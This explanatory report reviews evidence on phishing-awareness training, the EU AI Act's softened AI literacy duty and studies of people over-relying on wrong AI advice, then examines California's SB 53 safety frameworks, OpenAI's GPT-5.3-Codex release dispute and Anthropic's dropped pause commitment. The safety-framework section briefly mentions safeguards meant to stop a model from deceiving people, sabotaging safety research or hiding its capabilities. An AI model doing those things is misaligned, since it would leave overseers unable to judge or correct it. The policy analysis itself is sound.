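A phishing email appears to come from a trusted sender to get the reader to click a link, open a harmful file or type in a password. Many employers test staff by sending their own fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks lands on a page that explains the mistake, a method called embedded training. This setup is close to ideal for researchers because the employer can randomly assign staff to different training, then record how they respond to the next fake email during an ordinary working day.

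Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested phishing training for 15 months at a large company whose businesses range from logistics to finance. Each of 14,733 employees received eight fake emails. Half of them saw a training page if they fell for one, and the other half saw nothing. A specialist firm had designed the page according to published guidelines. Employees in the trained half went on to type in passwords or activate harmful attachments 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times in the untrained half.

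Employees' answers to a later questionnaire suggest a possible reason. Among those who remembered the page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have believed that the page had blocked a real attack. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, though, and the researchers treat the explanation as tentative. Nobody had to read the page, so the experiment doesn't show whether compulsory training would do better.

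A 2023 trial at UC San Diego Health covered both annual security courses and phishing tests. American health officials recommend taking the courses every year and running the tests monthly. All staff there must take an online security course each year. Ho and colleagues followed 19,789 employees through eight months of fake phishing emails. On average, 83.7% were up to date with the course, but employees who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue, having last taken it more than a year before. The hospital did not randomise the annual course, and the comparison would miss any benefit that every employee had kept from earlier years. Given how quickly quiz scores fade, such a benefit is unlikely to be large.

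The hospital did randomise the embedded training. It assigned employees to one of four training pages or to a control group that saw only an error message after clicking. Across all the emails, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about changes to the holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

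More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Many laboratory studies had found large benefits, but their volunteers had agreed to spend time on the material, while a hospital nurse who clicks on a fake email between patients has other work to do.

In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues tested which part of embedded training has any effect. They randomly divided 4,554 employees of a Swiss company into nine groups and sent everyone three fake emails over six weeks. Some groups saw a training page straight after a mistake. Others got an email from the IT department the next morning, copied to their manager, saying a second mistake would mean compulsory training. The table shows how often employees who failed at least one test failed again.

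| What happened after a mistake | Employees who failed at least once | Clicked in all three tests | Entered a password in two tests | Entered a password in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 15.0% | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 12.6% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 6.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 5.6% | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The warning did at least as well as the training page, although it taught employees nothing about phishing. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works as a reminder that phishing exists. In interviews, even employees who had failed repeatedly said they found little new or useful on the page. But the warning also threatened a consequence and notified the manager, so the experiment can't show how much of its effect came from reminding employees and how much from making them nervous. Six weeks is also too short to see whether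 either effect lasts.

More recent work suggests that an employer's own phishing figures can be misleading. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 19,341 university employees who received up to 17 fake emails between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. This gap overstates any harm done by the training page shown to those who clicked, because most of the repeated clicking came from lasting differences between employees, such as their technical skills or the pressure of their jobs. After allowing for these differences, the researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing the page raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Since everyone who clicked saw a page, they could not measure what would have happened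 without one.

Comparing one month with the next can mislead in the same way. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, published in 2025, describes a year-long programme that sent more than 13,000 fake emails and required anyone who failed to take a course. Its baseline was a round of emails sent in January, before any compulsory training. In San Diego, the failure rate varied by a factor of 17 between emails, so an employer with no untrained group for comparison could report a large improvement merely because the later emails were easier to spot.

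### What the more successful training had in common

People could fail the advisers' exam, and it covered enough material that they had to study. A quiz at the end of a video is a much weaker test. The San Diego hospital's annual course included quizzes, but employees who had just taken it clicked as often as anyone else. The hospital's interactive embedded pages made employees answer questions about an example email before they could finish. Those who finished were 19% less likely to fail a later test than colleagues who had left an interactive page unfinished. Employees who finished a plain-text page did no better than those who left one unfinished. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that answering the questions taught people something, because if careful employees were just more likely to finish any page, those who finished the text should have done better too. But the interactive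 pages took more effort and fewer people completed them, so those who did may have been unusually careful. To settle this, the hospital would have to make a random half of its staff finish the exercise.

What a page tells people also seems to matter. In the university's records, the pages that worked best explained how phishing plays on emotions and mental shortcuts, or told employees how to report a suspicious email. People who had clicked were hardly more likely to click again after seeing these pages. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email an employee had just fallen for did slightly worse than other pages. Employees may learn to recognise that particular email and miss the next one. However, the university did not assign the pages at random, and each went with a different fake email.

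The largest effect in any of the phishing studies came from helping employees at the moment they decided whether to click. In the 15-month experiment, the company added a short warning to the top of some of its fake emails, saying that the message looked suspicious. Employees who saw a warning clicked about two-thirds less often than those who didn't, and a longer warning that gave reasons did no better than the short one. *TrainShield* (2026) argues that courses have a limited effect because they take place outside the situations in which employees make decisions, and it proposes building training into the software people are using. However, the experiment put warnings only on fake emails. In real use they would also appear on harmless messages, and people might learn to ignore them.

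Timing matters less when the choice is between training someone right after a mistake and training them the next day. The Swiss company tried both and found no difference in later failures. But supervisors were also supposed to make sure people completed the delayed training, so the two groups differed in more than timing.

Managers made better use of harassment training than other employees, probably in part because they could act on it. Security training has tended to select people by their mistakes instead of their role, which works badly. Someone who ignores this month's fake email gets no training, yet hundreds of San Diego employees who had avoided seven emails in a row fell for the eighth. Job type was a better guide in the 15-month experiment. The most vulnerable employees were those who used a computer all day for one specialised program, such as a shop's sales software, and they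 did worse than field staff who rarely used a computer. An employer could use job type to choose a course for people before they make a mistake.

Giving more of the same training to employees who repeatedly fail phishing tests has not achieved much. The Swiss company made people who had failed twice take a compulsory course and saw no significant improvement. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier study in which employees who had failed at least five tests in two years had to take an intensive course. They still failed more often than their colleagues afterwards, though they may have improved from a worse starting point. If people click because they are busy or distracted, another explanation of what phishing looks like won't help them.

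Consequences seem to work better when people know about them before making a mistake. Advisers could not qualify until they had passed, and Swiss employees became more careful after learning what would happen if they failed a second time. San Diego employees knew that their results would not affect their jobs, which may be one reason so many closed the page. Rewarding employees with a box of chocolates for reporting a fake email did not help.

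Harsher penalties for clicking could discourage employees from reporting phishing emails, and those reports are more valuable than a few avoided clicks. In the 15-month experiment, employees could report suspicious emails with a button. In the last five months, they reported 918 real phishing emails, which led the researchers to 252 large attacks. About 6% of the untrained employees who fell for a fake email reported it immediately afterwards. Employees who expect to be punished for clicking have a good reason not to report it, which delays the security team's discovery of the attack.

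## The AI literacy duty and what AI training does to the use of AI

The EU's AI literacy duty applies to almost every organisation that uses AI at work, including a freelancer who drafts proposals with a chatbot. Until July 2026, these organisations had to aim for a "sufficient" level of literacy among their staff. Now they only have to take suitable measures, which makes it easier to comply by running a course that doesn't change how staff use AI. Experiments give some reason to worry about such courses, because people with AI training still followed wrong advice from AI, and in one experiment a short introduction made them follow it more.

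### From "ensure" to "support"

From 2 February 2025, organisations that provided or deployed AI had to "ensure" under Article 4 of the AI Act that the people working with it had "a sufficient level of AI literacy", though only "to their best extent". The duty covered employees as well as contractors and others who operated AI for the organisation. Neither the Act nor the European Commission defined "sufficient". Since 27 July 2026, their measures have only had to "support the development of AI literacy", and no organisation has to guarantee a particular level for any individual.

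The words "to their best extent" already limited the old duty to effort. The amendment removed the standard that this effort was supposed to reach. *EU AI Act Article 4* (2026), by Marc Clemens, who runs a platform for freelancers, therefore overstates the change by presenting it as a switch from a duty of result to a duty of effort. Under the old text, an authority could have asked whether the insurer's claims handlers knew enough to do their jobs. Now it can ask whether the insurer chose measures that suited the handlers, the claims system and the customers. If a test showed that half the handlers didn't know the system could be wrong, the insurer could answer that it never had to guarantee a level of knowledge. The authority could still treat the result as a sign that the insurer had chosen the wrong training course.

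The Commission had wanted to go further. In November 2025 it proposed ending the legal obligation and having the Commission and the member states only "encourage" organisations to train their staff (William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals*, 2025). The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and the EDPS, recommended keeping the duty on providers and deployers. The member states' governments largely sided with the Commission in their position of 13 March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

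Five days later, two European Parliament committees voted to keep the obligation, according to law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026). They specified that it did not guarantee a specific level of literacy for any individual, and they instructed the Commission to issue guidance. The full Parliament then backed a duty to take steps to improve literacy by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. In the final compromise, Parliament kept the binding duty but lost the requirement of a "sufficient level" of literacy.

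The lawmakers gave their reasons in recital 8 of the amending regulation. They wrote that stringent obligations would not suit every type of provider and deployer, and that unspecified "data" showed an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. They also thought that literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law required it. An earlier draft, the Council of the European Union's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), had called the old obligation "ineffective in achieving the objective", but the final recital omits that claim. There was little evidence for or against it, since national authorities were not due to start enforcing Article 4 until August 2026.

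The amendment also requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, to adopt recommendations that set common objectives. Firms will probably copy the examples, which could then become the accepted meaning of the duty. The Commission has tried to prevent this for its existing collection of more than 40 literacy programmes. It warns that copying one does not create a presumption of compliance, and that it checks submissions only for minimum transparency and reliability.

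### What the authorities accept as proof

The Commission's main guidance on Article 4 is a set of questions and answers. The law firm Sidley reproduces the 2025 version as *AI Literacy*. It says organisations don't need a certificate or have to measure what employees know, and "can keep an internal record of trainings and/or other guiding initiatives". The Commission updated the guidance on 27 July 2026, the day the new wording took effect, and Clemens quotes the same lines about records and certificates from the updated version.

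The guidance does set a minimum. An organisation should give staff a general understanding of AI, work out whether it is a provider or a deployer, consider the risks of its own systems, and base its training on that analysis. Giving staff the instructions for use may be "ineffective and insufficient". Even a company whose employees only use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate texts should tell them about specific risks such as invented facts. The Commission also thinks penalties are more likely if an incident happened because staff lacked training, so training records matter most after an incident.

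National authorities supervise the duty, and they have started at very different speeds. Member states should have named their authorities by August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight had notified the Commission of a single contact point, according to Gao (2026), a journalist at the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Netherlands put a bill to designate its supervisors out for public consultation only in April 2026, according to SAIG's timeline of the Dutch rules. By then, the Dutch data protection authority had published a four-step plan that ends with evaluating the training. In Spain, the AI supervisor AESIA's web page *Article 4* repeats the Commission's answers, including the one about internal records.

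Germany's supervisor, the Bundesnetzagentur (federal network agency), has published the most detailed reading of the new text. In *AI literacy*, the agency says organisations do not need standardised courses, outside certification, an AI officer or regular advance checks by the authority. It recommends recording the type, content and length of each measure and who took part, so that organisations can "prove at any time that they comply". It also advises them to evaluate regularly whether the training met its objectives, and warns that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

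A firm that follows only the advice about records will have documented its training but won't know whether anyone learned from it. The published advice gives the firm little reason to expect an inspector to ask about learning. Much depends on how authorities handle cases once they open them, and in the first months of their enforcement powers, their public work on Article 4 has consisted mainly of guidance.

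### Is a training log now enough?

The amended law requires firms only to take measures, but a log showing that a firm took them isn't full proof of compliance. The measures still have to suit the staff and the use of AI, and a list of names and dates doesn't show that they do. In practice, though, an authority with a small staff may well check only the list.

Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, a policy brief for the think tank Interface, explain why such a list would have so little value. They found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires, and they suggest three reasons. Employers mostly train people to be productive with AI, whereas the law concerns whether they understand how it fails. Nobody sets a minimum quality for courses, so a vendor can sell one that looks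 compliant without testing whether it teaches anything. There is also no validated way to measure AI literacy in a workforce. The web edition, which Interface revised to reflect the amendment, drops the flat statement about missing evidence but keeps all three concerns.

They propose matching the training, and the proof, to what each person does with AI. The tiers are cumulative, so someone in the oversight tier also needs what the other two tiers cover.

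| Tier | Who belongs to it | What they should understand | What the employer should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Staff, contractors and service providers | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, and general risks such as invented output and leaked data | A record of awareness training or something equivalent |
| Operational | People whose role requires an AI system | How that system fails, how to check its output, and when to refer a problem to someone else | Training records for that system, and written reasons linking the training to roles and risks |
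| Oversight | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | How to recognise malfunction and bias, and when and how to override the system | A documented assessment of competence, repeated every year or when the system changes |

This would improve on the insurer's single video for everyone. But the employer has to assess competence only in the top tier, and the law's definition of high-risk determines who is in that tier. If the insurer's claims system falls outside the definition, as the draft guidelines suggest, the claims handlers belong to the operational tier. The insurer would have to keep training records and write a page of reasons, but it would not have to test whether handlers can spot a wrongful refusal. A firm could fix this by assessing anyone whose mistakes would seriously harm a customer, whatever the legal category.

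Velasco and colleagues oppose certificates for now. They want governments to work with industry, training providers and researchers to commission a validated test, and to certify people only once the test works. A certificate introduced today would reward untested courses and make them look rigorous. Waiting leaves buyers with even less information when they choose courses, but a misleading certificate would be hard to withdraw once thousands of employees had it on their CVs.

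### The argument for a modest duty

Defenders of the amendment can point to freelancers. Clemens advises one-person businesses to write a single page on which AI tools they use, what could go wrong and what they do about it, and to keep a short dated list of what they have learned. That seems about right for a freelancer who uses a chatbot to polish English. A duty to prove a "sufficient" level would push her towards a paid course just for the certificate. AI Campus, a German platform that offers free AI courses, welcomes the amendment in *EU AI Act* (2026) as a pragmatic adjustment that kept the duty in place.

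Defenders of the amendment can also say that strict duties remain where mistakes do the most damage. The amendment did not change the substance of Article 26, which sets requirements for the people who oversee high-risk systems. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must still meet those requirements, and keeping a log will not be enough.

This defence works better for the freelancer than for the bank. Article 26 will not apply to uses such as credit scoring until December 2027, so until then the bank has only the softened literacy duty under the AI Act. Some consequential systems will never count as high-risk, so Article 26 will never cover them. The lawmakers' main evidence was about smaller enterprises, but they softened the duty for everyone. They could have kept the "sufficient level" requirement for large deployers and relaxed it for small ones, much as the GDPR has a lighter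 record-keeping rule for organisations below a certain size.

### How many employers train their staff

In 2025, 20% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees used AI, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat figures that Interface cites. The share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Among large enterprises across the EU, it was 55%.

AI training lagged behind workers' need for it, at least before the duty began. In a 2024 survey of workers in 11 EU countries by Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, about four in ten said they needed to develop their AI skills, but only 15% had taken any AI training in the previous year. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark with the national statistics office for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), and roughly three in ten had received training from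 their employer. The Danish figure is higher partly because the survey covered only 11 occupations in which chatbots are useful, such as teaching, accounting and software development.

Employers' encouragement changed how much people used AI. In the Danish survey, 83% of workers whose employers encouraged chatbots had used one, compared with 47% of those without encouragement. But many employees who use AI at work don't always check its output. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of it.

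All three surveys took place before Article 4 applied, so they provide a baseline but can't show what the duty has achieved. Asking the Cedefop question again would show whether more people now receive training, but not whether they check AI output more often, which would be more useful for judging a literacy duty.

### What happens when trained people get wrong advice

Using AI well means accepting its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, which is following wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is overriding correct advice. A course can reduce one and increase the other. Suppose the insurer's training makes its handlers so suspicious of the AI that they catch 45 wrongful refusals in every 1,000 claims instead of 15, but also overturn 50 correct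 refusals. The insurer would wrongly refuse 30 fewer claims but pay 50 that it doesn't owe. Researchers who counted only the caught errors would conclude that the training had worked.

Professional expertise gives limited protection against wrong AI advice. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with an AI system that gave a deliberately wrong rating for 12 of them. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. More experienced participants also relied less on AI in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, though the researchers caution that such people may also ignore good advice. Time pressure increased reliance, which is a concern for claims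 handlers with a daily target.

Training in AI might help where medical experience does not. The most direct test on professionals is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half the physicians, chosen at random, got sound advice on every case, while the other half got advice with deliberate errors on three of them.

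Physicians who got the flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. All of them had received 20 hours of training, far more than most employers would offer, and had been taught to expect mistakes, so even a serious course doesn't make people immune to automation bias. But the trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course reduced that bias. The trial was also small, and a written case lacks the patient, the colleagues and the further tests that might alert a doctor to an error.

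Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru did include an untrained group in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025). They randomly gave some high school students a text explaining how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. Students who had read it were also more likely to ignore correct suggestions. A general warning that AI makes mistakes gives people a reason to distrust it but doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong.

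Teaching people how to get good results from AI may make their work less accurate. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group for *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). About half of them analysed a company's brands using interview notes and a spreadsheet, a task designed so that GPT-4, then the leading model, would tend to get it wrong. Consultants without AI reached the right answer 84.5% of the time, compared with about 70% for those with GPT-4 alone and about 60% for those who also received an overview of how to write effective prompts.

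Today's models would probably solve that task, so the percentages are out of date. The pattern is more worrying, because the overview resembles the productivity training that Velasco and colleagues say most employers provide. A plausible explanation is that learning to use the tool well made the consultants more confident in whatever it produced. Consultants with access to GPT-4 did much better than those without it on a separate set of tasks that suited the model, so an employer who measured only those tasks would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

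In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (2022), Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin randomly varied whether people got a tutorial, whether it was interactive, and whether it covered machine learning in general or the specific model they were about to use. People who were good at the task relied less on the model in cases where they could outperform it, but only if the tutorial was interactive and about that model. No version of the tutorial affected people who were poor at the task.

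This makes sense, since a person who can't judge the machine's answers has to trust all of them or none. It also fits the phishing results, where interactive exercises looked more promising than plain pages. For the insurer, it suggests a course built from the claims system's own mistakes, for handlers who already know insurance well. The insurer would also need to maintain that knowledge. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a study in which doctors who had routinely used AI became worse at detecting abnormalities without it, and handlers who rarely assess a claim from scratch might lose their skill in the same way.

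Together these experiments give weak support to a duty that employers can meet with a general introduction. But they cover few occupations and mostly measure behaviour within hours of a lesson, so a longer programme with repeated practice might do better. Employers also control the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, notes that automation bias seems to vary with all three. If opening the original file took one minute instead of ten, more handlers would probably do it, whatever they remembered from the course.

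### What an AI literacy score measures

Employers who want more than a completion record could test staff's AI literacy before and after training. Tomáš Lintner's *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (2024) found 16 scales. Thirteen rely on self-ratings, and only three test what people can do. Researchers developed the scales for students, teachers and the general public, not for people who use a particular system at work.

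In most of the scales, the questions are consistent with one another and measure the components they are supposed to. But few researchers had checked whether a scale gives the same person a similar score twice, or whether the score changes when the person learns something. An employer who compares scores before and after a course needs a scale that does both. No one had tested whether any of the scales works equally well across cultures, so a company with offices in Lisbon and Helsinki couldn't safely compare the two offices' scores.

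Another problem with self-ratings is that a course can increase people's confidence without improving their judgement. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population that worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy scores were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. The researchers found the same pattern in a second study with 452 people. They didn't train anyone, so the finding doesn't show that courses cause overconfidence. It does suggest that employers shouldn't assume employees with the highest AI literacy scores need the least supervision.

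*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) shows that a total score can hide which skills people gained. Participants who learned about language models by acting out how one is trained scored 55.22 on a ten-item literacy scale, compared with 51.44 for the control group. The largest difference was in data literacy, and they also scored higher on understanding AI concepts and on programming AI. The groups did not differ significantly on recognising when an AI is trying to persuade them (5.53 against 5.42) or on AI ethics. An insurer could not tell from the total alone whether the training had worked for its claims handlers, because that would depend on which items mattered for refusing a claim, and programming is probably not one of them.

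A better measure for the insurer would be how often handlers accept wrong recommendations and overturn right ones. It would be specific to one system and couldn't be used to compare companies, so it can't replace the general test that Velasco and colleagues want. But the insurer doesn't have to wait for that test to find out whether its own course works.

### A law firm that had the rules and the training

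In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious New York law firm, apologised to a federal bankruptcy judge for a court filing with AI-generated errors, including invented citations. The firm had an AI policy and required its lawyers to complete training before using its AI tools. The training included warnings that AI can make up cases and instructions to verify everything.

Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner, wrote to the judge that the people preparing the filing had not followed the policy. The firm's separate procedure for checking citations should have caught the errors however they arose, but it also failed. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner noticed the errors.

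This was a gap between policy and practice. The rule was sound, since looking up the citations would have shown that some were false. More teaching about how language models work would probably have helped little, because the firm had already warned its lawyers about this exact risk. Dietderich's letter does not establish why they skipped the check. Urgency may have contributed, or the filing may have looked finished, as AI-written text usually does.

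This failure shows that a court or client could have learned little about this document from the firm's training records. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because nobody outside the firm knows how many invented citations its lawyers caught before filing. An opposing law firm found the errors because it had the skill and a financial reason to read every citation. A customer whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim also has a financial reason to check the decision, but usually sees only the refusal letter.

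## Safety frameworks that AI developers must publish and follow

Since January 2026, California law has required the largest AI developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. Violating a framework can lead to a fine, but each company decides how strict its framework is and can later weaken it. Both problems appeared in February 2026, when OpenAI defended a release by reading its own framework more narrowly than its critics did, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it could not make a model safe.

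### How a framework should govern a release

A framework's safeguards apply only once a model reaches a capability threshold, the point at which it could do severe harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, rates a model "high" in cybersecurity if it could automate attacks that now require scarce human skill.

Before a release, testers give the model hacking tasks to find out whether it has reached the threshold. If it has, the company must add safeguards, such as automatically blocking dangerous requests or restricting who may use the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the executives, who make the decision. The company then publishes a report, often called a system card, that summarises the tests and safeguards.

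A framework changes what a developer does only if a bad test result can delay a release or make it more expensive. If the developer skips a promised test, there is a policy–practice gap. Even when it runs the test conscientiously, there can be a means–ends gap, because its testers may miss an ability that a determined attacker would find. Outsiders usually see only the final report, which the developer writes itself.

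### What the law adds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of models used only internally. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the law doesn't specify how low the thresholds or how strong the safeguards must be. The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

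Under SB 53, a developer that fails to follow its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For developers with annual revenues above $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Frontier developers below that threshold must publish a shorter report and notify the state of incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

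SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. A company has a defence if it shows that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law provides no such defence for failing to follow the framework, so a developer that honestly misread its own rules could still be liable.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, whatever they have promised. It presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a lower threshold than California's (DLA Piper, 2025). The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply, and its safety and security chapter requires a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the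 safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Providers that don't sign must comply some other way, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Models covered | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
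| Who sees the framework | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The EU's AI Office; the public may get only a summary |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

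For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the European maximum would be $600 million.

The code also requires companies to assign responsibility for safety. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must decide who oversees each systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. It must then give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company could draw up the organisational chart quickly. Providing computing power is better evidence that it is committed to safety in practice, because the safety team may need the same machines as the people trying to finish the product.

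### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires safeguards for such models that are meant to stop the model itself from misbehaving, such as by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

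The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release and had therefore broken SB 53. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". According to the safety report OpenAI published with the model, the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

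If high cyber capability alone triggers the safeguards, OpenAI's own rating of the model determines whether it needed them, and the only question is whether it had them. If the model must also be capable of long-range autonomy, someone has to determine whether it was autonomous enough. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Its framework treats long-range autonomy as a research topic and sets no threshold for it.

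The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but finishing a long coding task in a test may not require the kind of independence the framework was meant to cover.

A reader can't settle the dispute from the framework and the safety report alone. Minutes or emails from before the release might show whether staff had always understood the passage as OpenAI now explains it, or adopted that reading when the safeguards threatened to delay the launch. The full test results would show how close the model came to whatever score OpenAI considered worrying. An inspector would also need to know which protections the company had in place, since the Midas Project could only infer their absence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the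 relevant documents and said they did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's position is weak on timing, because a clarification that appears with the model gives outsiders no chance to object before the release. If the company had noticed that the passage was unclear, it could have corrected the framework first. SB 53 puts little pressure on developers to do so, because it gives them 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. On one reading, a developer could change a rule, release a model the next day and tell the public about the change a few weeks later.

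The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, there had been no public finding or penalty over the release. The lack of a public case doesn't clear OpenAI, but it leaves the company's interpretation in place, much as employers' interpretations of discrimination law remained in place until a judge examined them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Even that modest duty becomes hard to enforce if a company can also decide after the fact what an unclear passage means.

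### Anthropic's promise to pause

A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by openly withdrawing it. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more capable models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. This commitment applied even if every competitor carried on. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the commitment.

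Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also said that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company could not implement some of the strictest safeguards alone.

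The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. It still intends to delay development in some circumstances, such as when its leaders believe both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

The argument about competition is serious, because a pause by one of several evenly matched companies might reduce its influence and delay dangerous models by only a few months. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when keeping it would hurt the company. The revised condition is also much harder to check. Outsiders could have compared the old promise with the tests and safeguards Anthropic reported, but they can't easily find out what its leaders believe about their position relative to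 competitors.

The revision narrowed any gap between policy and practice by weakening the policy. An auditor comparing Anthropic's conduct with its current commitments would find fewer possible breaches than before, even if nobody at the company had changed how they worked. But keeping the promise on paper might have been worse, because if Anthropic's leaders had already decided that they would never pause alone, it would have misled everyone who relied on it.

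SB 53 would not have prevented the change. It requires a developer to justify a material modification, but the justification doesn't have to be good, and the new version doesn't have to be as protective as the old one. The law may not have covered the promise at all, because in December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the California requirements and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company can therefore put its ambitious promises in one document and its enforceable ones in another, though the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to both.

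Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

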